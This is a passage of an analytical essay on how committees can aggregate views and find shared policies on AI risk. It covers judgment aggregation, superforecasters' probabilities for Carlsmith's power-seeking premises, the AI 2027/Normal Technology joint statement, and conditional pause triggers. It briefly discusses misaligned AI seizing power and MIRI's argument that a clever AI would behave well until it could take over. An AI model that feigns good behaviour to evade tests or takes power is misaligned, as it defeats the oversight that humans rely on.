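Premise-based voting also gives some members a reason to lie. Sam thinks AI is near but doesn't want a halt. If he votes against both claims, only Ruth still votes that AI is near, and the halt fails. He gains nothing by lying in a vote on the halt itself. Dietrich and List show that members who want the group to hold the right reasons have no motive to misreport their views. They also show that if everyone cares only about the outcome, the two methods give the same decision once members vote strategically.

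Whoever chooses the questions has more power than Sam. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a hypothetical central bank whose chair wants the board to predict inflation, although two of its three members don't expect any. The chair takes inflation off the agenda and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. One of the two doubters expects no growth, and the other doesn't think growth would cause inflation, so both claims pass two to one, and together they imply inflation.

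The same trick works on the panel in either direction. A chair who opposes a halt can merge the two claims into a single premise, "AI is near and alignment is failing", which only Ruth accepts, while a chair who wants a halt can replace the vote on it with separate votes on its premises. List and Pettit point out that there is no neutral way to say which claims are the premises, because someone who is sure that a halt would be wrong may reason backwards and reject one of the claims that support it. Dietrich proves that once a group has more than one question to answer, any rule that always gives complete and consistent answers is open to at least some such manipulation, unless it lets one member decide or ignores the votes.

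### The same problem with probabilities

List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgements and treat pooling credences as a separate task, but a similar problem arises there. Suppose one expert gives two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each expert's two probabilities gives 9% in both cases. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each premise first gives 0.5 and 0.5, and multiplying those gives 25%, a figure neither expert would accept.

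The averages don't show that members who are confident of one premise doubt the other. This is the effect of correlated inputs described earlier, but the correlation here is negative, so multiplying the averages gives a figure that is too high rather than too low.

The one good reason to mix premises from different people is that they have expertise in different subjects. If the first expert builds chips and the second studies alignment, and the first premise is about timelines and the second about alignment, it makes sense to use each expert's figure for their own subject, which gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The 25% is right only for someone who thinks either expert could be right about either premise, regardless of who is right about the other premise.

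### How superforecasters judged Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's six-premise argument. In September 2022, 21 of them made forecasts individually. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where others joined in, and made final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters' figures below are medians.

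| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Major failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Power lost | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total given directly | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final medians multiply to a fifth of the total that the superforecasters gave directly, while in September the product was three times the direct total. One cause is that the median for each premise can come from a different person. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, which multiplies to 4%, but the median of the three people's own totals is 18%.

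The other cause is that some forecasters' totals don't match the probabilities they gave the premises. In the September figures that Good Judgment collected, one forecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the total is 15%. In both cases the total equals the forecaster's figure for the fifth premise, so both forecasters may have misread one of the questions. The individual forecasts from May aren't in the public spreadsheet, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the final gap.

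The September figures are detailed enough to try several methods. The calculations from individual premises leave out one forecaster whose answers were incomplete.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the median for each premise, then multiply | 0.9% |
| Take the mean for each premise, then multiply | 0.9% |
| Multiply each person's premises, then take the median | 0.14% |
| Multiply each person's premises, then take the mean | 1.5% |
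| Take the median of the totals people gave | 0.3% |

The highest answer is about ten times the lowest, even though the forecasters' opinions are the same in each case. The mean of their own totals is the natural choice for expected losses, but more than half of that 1.5% comes from a single forecaster whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 16%. The median describes the typical forecaster better and is barely affected by that person's estimate.

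Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about what would happen after misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks such a failure has a 40% chance of growing until people permanently lose power, and they put it at 5%. They nearly agree about the chance of the damage itself, which comes to 14% on his figures and 10% on their medians. By May the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and his overall estimate would double to about 10% if he adopted their figures for those.

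Carlsmith and the forecasters also disagree about whether losing power would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

He has lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written reviews mostly didn't persuade him, he is unsure how far a good record on short-term forecasts carries over to forecasts about 2070, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he is. The superforecasters' estimates also depend on the question. Asked separately, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of both, but this allows 130 years after 2070 for the catastrophe to occur.

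### A procedure for a funder or committee

1. Agree on the premises, their wording and how the conclusion follows from them before anyone reveals a view. Let every member propose premises, so that the chair doesn't control the list.
2. Have each member privately write down a conditional probability for every premise, and a direct estimate of the total.
3. Multiply each member's premises and show them the result next to their direct estimate. This would have caught the 5% and 15% above.
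4. Combine the members' totals only after they have corrected them, and report the spread as well as the average.
5. Keep the premise figures, and use them to decide what to investigate.

Probabilities also preserve information that a vote loses. Suppose the panel members give 0.9 to each claim they accept and 0.1 to each they reject. The chance that both claims are true is then 81% for Ruth and 9% each for Sam and Tess, with a mean of 33%. If a halt is justified whenever that chance is above 20%, the panel should back it, even though Sam and Tess would vote against it.

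A member can distort the mean by exaggerating. In a group of ten, someone who reports 95% instead of 5% moves the mean by nine percentage points. The median is much harder to move, so a committee that doesn't trust its members to report honestly may prefer it, though the median also ignores sincere outliers.

### Dividing the budget instead

A group can divide its money among its members' views without agreeing on one. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains how the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides money among several sets of assumptions about values, facts and methods ("worldviews") according to how credible it finds each. A committee on AI risk could do the same on a smaller scale, with one share for people who expect alignment to fail and another for people who mainly fear misuse.

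Coefficient Giving mainly argues that some values have no common scale. If one person cares about everyone who might ever live and another about people alive today, there may be no neutral way to compare their projects. The organization also cites the falling returns discussed earlier, and argues that a funder already active in several areas can change direction faster when the evidence changes.

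Coefficient Giving also gives the case against splitting money across worldviews. A funder who knew which worldview was best should put all its money into that one, and philanthropists can bear that risk better than investors because they face no equivalent of bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving thinks small donors and donors with strong convictions can reasonably concentrate on one area.

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects specifically to fixed yearly shares because they can leave every side worse off. Suppose that this year another million dollars would buy 10 units of progress on alignment, while the last million in the misuse budget buys only 2 units of protection. Next year the positions are reversed. If the misuse side lends a million now and gets a million back next year, each side loses 2 units and gains 10.

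Letting the sides trade would fix this, but Sempere considers that a hack because the terms would depend on who negotiates better. He would rather estimate how much one kind of progress is worth relative to the other and fund whatever is best each year. He admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work, so for now trading looks more practical.

A committee on AI risk has less reason to divide its money over differences in values than a funder choosing between helping chickens and helping children. Most of the root disagreements about extinction in the podcast study were about causes, forecasts and facts. People who share values can average their credences and compare projects on one scale, so diminishing returns give them a better reason to divide the money. Division fails when one side's projects undo the other's, as when one share funds the release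 of open models and another funds efforts to restrict them. It also doesn't help Ruth, Sam and Tess, because a halt can't be divided among them.

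## Measures that people with opposed forecasts can both support

Ruth, Sam and Tess can't divide a halt among themselves, but all three might support a rule that makes AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their models, even if they never settle their argument. Ruth wants evidence to justify the halt. Sam expects the reports to show that alignment is going well. Tess thinks researchers have decades to fix alignment and wants them to have more recorded failures to study.

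### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

Legal scholars call this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People agree on a particular result and a modest explanation for it, but not on the deeper theory behind it. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. One supporter may believe that people have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine.

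His longer example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence on how small changes in a sentence affected crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had imposed.

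An agreement like this lets busy people reach a decision. Those who lose a vote lose only that decision, since nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs, and the group can change course when new facts come in. But Sunstein warns that agreement doesn't guarantee a good result. The sentencing guidelines were based on past sentences, so they carried over any ignorance or prejudice those sentences reflected.

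*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to the split in AI policy between people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned with much more capable future systems. It recommends these agreements when a disagreement can't be resolved quickly and the two sides share an urgent practical problem. It suggests four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that secretly shape what people see and do. One side might want to restrict such tools because companies already use them to watch and nudge customers, and the other because a future government could use them to make its values permanent.

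Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed closely on concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost influence over policy. These cases make it plausible that agreement helps researchers influence policy, but a few chosen examples can't show that unity caused the scientists' success.

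### The statement of November 2025

The strongest test of the idea so far involves two groups of writers with opposed forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change.

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a joint statement, the others rewrote it until it represented their views, and Clara Collier edited and published it in November as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its main shared policies are:

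- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
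- Governments should watch for rapid AI improvement in secret, and companies should quickly publish information about abilities, safety methods and incidents.

They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that it should not be the only defence, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

The two sides have different reasons for opposing secret development. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will improve explosively once it automates AI research, so secrecy could hide the most dangerous period from anyone able to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, and they want disclosure partly to find out whether they are wrong. They also think outsiders need this information to oversee companies even if AI never improves itself.

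On critical systems, both sides start from the view that any AI might be misaligned. *AI 2027* says it may make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that a system is safe. It argues for keeping AI out of critical systems until then because it predicts that every safeguard except alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other safeguards more and expect controlling AI to remain a human job in the long run. So the two sides agree about today's systems but might well disagree if a developer produced good evidence that a model was aligned.

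### How the statement looks a year later

Both sides also thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with most people still in work and AIs unable to "independently discover new science".

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checkers.

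Whether this contradicts the forecast depends mostly on the word "independently". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because a person chose the direction, the forecast still holds on a strict reading. Someone could also argue that mathematics isn't science, since it needs no experiments. But AI has more than two years left to take over Alpöge's part of the work, and the forecast now looks more likely than not to fail.

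Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their expectations too. When they signed the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave much earlier dates, which are hard to reconcile with the shared view that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less. Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that their framework is correct unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They have founded a research group to collect evidence on this and on whether AI can improve itself.

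The two sides' forecasts for 2029 have therefore moved apart, which makes it possible to see which shared policies needed the shared forecasts:

| Shared policy | If strong AGI might arrive before 2029 |
|---|---|
| Transparency and auditing | Still makes sense to both sides, but is more urgent |
| Government expertise | Still makes sense, if governments can hire quickly |
| No AI control of critical systems | Unchanged, because it depends on how well people can verify AI, not on dates |
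| Watching for secret rapid development | More urgent |
| Safeguards besides alignment | Agreement weakens, because one side expects them to fail on strong AGI |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Agreement may end |

The last policy depended most on the forecasts. Both sides described AI as a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and said that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2027 can still want hospitals to use today's models, but has little reason to assume that the next few generations should spread just as freely.

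The policy on secrecy has become more relevant, because Anthropic's redactions hid much of the evidence in METR's assessment of the company, which is the kind of information the policy would have companies publish. This is not a secret intelligence explosion, since Anthropic gave METR access and METR published a conclusion. But the hidden evidence is as necessary for testing Narayanan and Kapoor's theory as it is for the forecasts in *AI 2027*.

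### Twenty policies and five futures

Negotiation between opponents is one way to find shared measures. Another is to describe several possible futures and look for measures that are useful in all of them. CFG's *AI Preparedness* does this for Europe. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, is a think tank, and it uses five scenarios:

- *Plateau*: progress slows, and open models spread widely.
- *Big AI*: progress continues at its current pace, and a few companies dominate.
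- *Arms Race*: the United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
- *Diplomacy*: a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to cooperate.
- *Takeoff*: AI automates its own development and improves very quickly.

Seven CFG team members independently assessed more than forty measures. They scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability (how easily it could win support) and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario and stated how confident they were in recommending it. Each evaluator then chose a top ten. CFG kept twenty measures that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which scenario came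 true.

Six of the twenty show the range:

| Measure | Urgency | Tractability | Difficulty | Among the most useful in | Least pressing in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund basic AI safety science | 3 | 3 | 1 | Arms Race | Plateau |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure from hackers | 3 | 3 | 2 | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
| Hire AI experts into government | 3 | 2 | 3 | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
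| Make it easier to build AI data centres | 3 | 2 | 2 | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
| Make models harder to misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 | Plateau | Big AI |
| Develop ways to verify international AI agreements | 2 | 2 | 3 | Arms Race, Diplomacy | Plateau |

Safety research and government expertise are also in the joint statement, so people reached them by two quite different methods. To show why governments need to hire quickly, CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that took three and a half years to write a 500-page report on AI and published it three weeks before ChatGPT came out. The report doesn't mention large language models. Britain, by contrast, recruited former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff into its AI Security Institute within months.

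CFG's test is weaker evidence of common ground than the joint statement, because seven colleagues imagining five futures may agree on things that a real opponent would reject. CFG also selected measures for how well they strengthen Europe's position, not for how well they reduce the risk of catastrophe. The scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress and the behaviour of companies and states, and none is simply a world where every known alignment method fails. Someone who expects that world would probably object to building more data centres, even if the measure scores well in all five of CFG's scenarios.

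CFG describes the scores as indicative and acknowledges that they don't capture how the measures depend on one another. This is a considerable gap, because CFG also warns against picking individual measures, since missing ones undermine the rest. A government that can afford only five of the twenty can't tell from the scores which five would work together.

### RAND's search for common ground

The research organisation RAND looked for agreement on aims instead of measures. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI systems and competing states have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. They hope that agreement on these aims will turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

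This might appeal to rival governments as well as rival forecasters. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper at Fudan University, highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". A superintelligence would threaten both countries if nobody controlled it, and would threaten either country if the other controlled it.

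People can share these aims and still want opposite policies. An American official might think that winning the race is the only way to keep control of the country's future, while a supporter of a halt thinks that the race is the surest way to lose it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related RAND paper, is more specific. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restricting progress, so that it avoids disaster and keeps its options open whatever course AI takes. Even this strategy isn't neutral, because Chinese planners could mistake the work on countering weapons for part of a race, and someone who expects unrestricted progress to be fatal can't accept a strategy that doesn't restrict it.

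### Where agreement is thinner than it looks

Shared wording can hide a disagreement about how much to do. The joint statement supports investment in alignment research without naming a sum, and asks governments to be "on the lookout" for secret development without saying how to respond if they find it. Legislators do something similar when they require regulation to be "feasible" and leave officials to decide what that means. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out that such agreements can conceal large disagreements about particular cases. Stix and Maas call an agreement on vague principles the worst of both worlds, because it discourages people from discussing their differences and still produces no policy.

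A rough calculation shows how large the hidden disagreement can be. It again uses the 20% and 0.12% risk estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study and values a life at $10 million. If mandatory audits would remove a tenth of the risk, they are worth about $200,000 per person to the median concerned participant and $1,200 to the median sceptic. Both should support audits that cost $100 per person, but only the concerned participant should support audits that cost $5,000. The sceptic may have other reasons to want audits, such as preventing fraud, which would narrow the gap a little.

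The remedy is to make the agreement more specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction can move to particulars. Here, that would mean naming who audits which models, at what cost, and what happens to a company that fails. Some agreements won't survive this, but it is better to find that out before a law depends on them. The calculation also suggests that many disagreements about strength don't matter in practice, because much useful oversight costs far less than $1,200 per person.

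A more serious objection is that measures acceptable to everyone may be too weak if the worst forecasts are right. Even if every policy in the joint statement were adopted, a company that reported what it was doing and passed its audits could still build superintelligence, which could kill everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

One reply is that signing the statement doesn't stop anyone from campaigning for more. Someone who accepts the *AI 2027* forecast can support audits with Narayanan and Kapoor and stronger measures with other people. Audits may also produce evidence that persuades others to back those stronger measures. But attention is limited, and a parliament that has just passed a transparency law may consider AI dealt with. Stix and Maas similarly worry that a quick agreement on one policy can end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. For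 someone who expects superintelligence within two years, the delay to stronger measures could outweigh the benefits of the transparency law.

On some choices, people with opposed forecasts can't support the same option. A developer either releases a model's weights or keeps them private, and can't take them back after release. CFG acknowledges that the same measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against merging their view with *AI 2027*. Their warning applies to choices like these, where the right answer depends on which forecast is true. Signing the joint statement two months later didn't contradict that warning, because people can agree on audits without merging their views of the future.

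### Measures that wait for an event

People who disagree about whether to do something now can sometimes agree on the conditions under which they would do it. For example, the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty includes a conditional pause. Optimists can support it because they expect the pause never to begin, and pessimists can support it because they expect the pause to begin soon.

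Suppose a halt is worth 50 if the next generation of AI is dangerous and costs 10 if it is safe. A pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that it is dangerous, and an optimist thinks there is a 5% chance. A test would raise the alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The expected values are:

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 26 | −7 |
| Halt only if the test raises the alarm | 23.6 | 1.1 |
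| Never halt | 0 | 0 |

The two disagree completely about halting now, but both prefer the conditional halt to no halt. The pessimist gives up only 2.4 to get the optimist's support.

The agreement depends on how good the test is and when the halt starts. If the test caught fewer than 38% of dangerous systems, the optimist would be better off without it, because false alarms would do more harm than the rare success would do good. If a halt that starts after the alarm does only half as much good as one that starts now, the pessimist's value for the conditional halt falls to 11.6 and the optimist's to almost nothing. MIRI would expect both problems, since it argues that a clever AI would behave well until it had a real chance of taking over. A trigger based on the computing power used in training avoids part of this objection, because a model can't hide how much the developer used, but computing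 power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Choosing the event is difficult too. If the joint statement had included an agreement to act once AI could "independently discover new science", the parties would now be arguing about how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's. A computer-checked proof of a named problem would have been a much clearer trigger, but a poor one, because participants in the 2023 study thought such a proof would hardly change the risk. A trigger based on how much AI speeds up research would be more relevant. But METR's estimate for Anthropic is so uncertain that nobody could be sure whether research there had passed twice its old speed. To deal with this, an agreement could name an evaluator in advance and specify what happens when the evidence is unclear.

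Governments also have to prepare in advance. A pause will be hard to enforce if states can't check one another's data centres. CFG rates verification technology as least pressing in the Plateau scenario, but notes that building it in quiet times would leave Europe ready if conditions changed. Officials can also practise their response. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants face a security crisis that is also a sign of approaching transformative AI, and work through it with a simulated National Security Advisor. People who have signed the same trigger could use such an exercise to test whether they would take the same action.

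The two sides that issued the joint statement are still working together on measurements that would show which of their forecasts is coming true. Those measurements could supply better triggers, provided both sides agree what each result would mean before anyone knows it.
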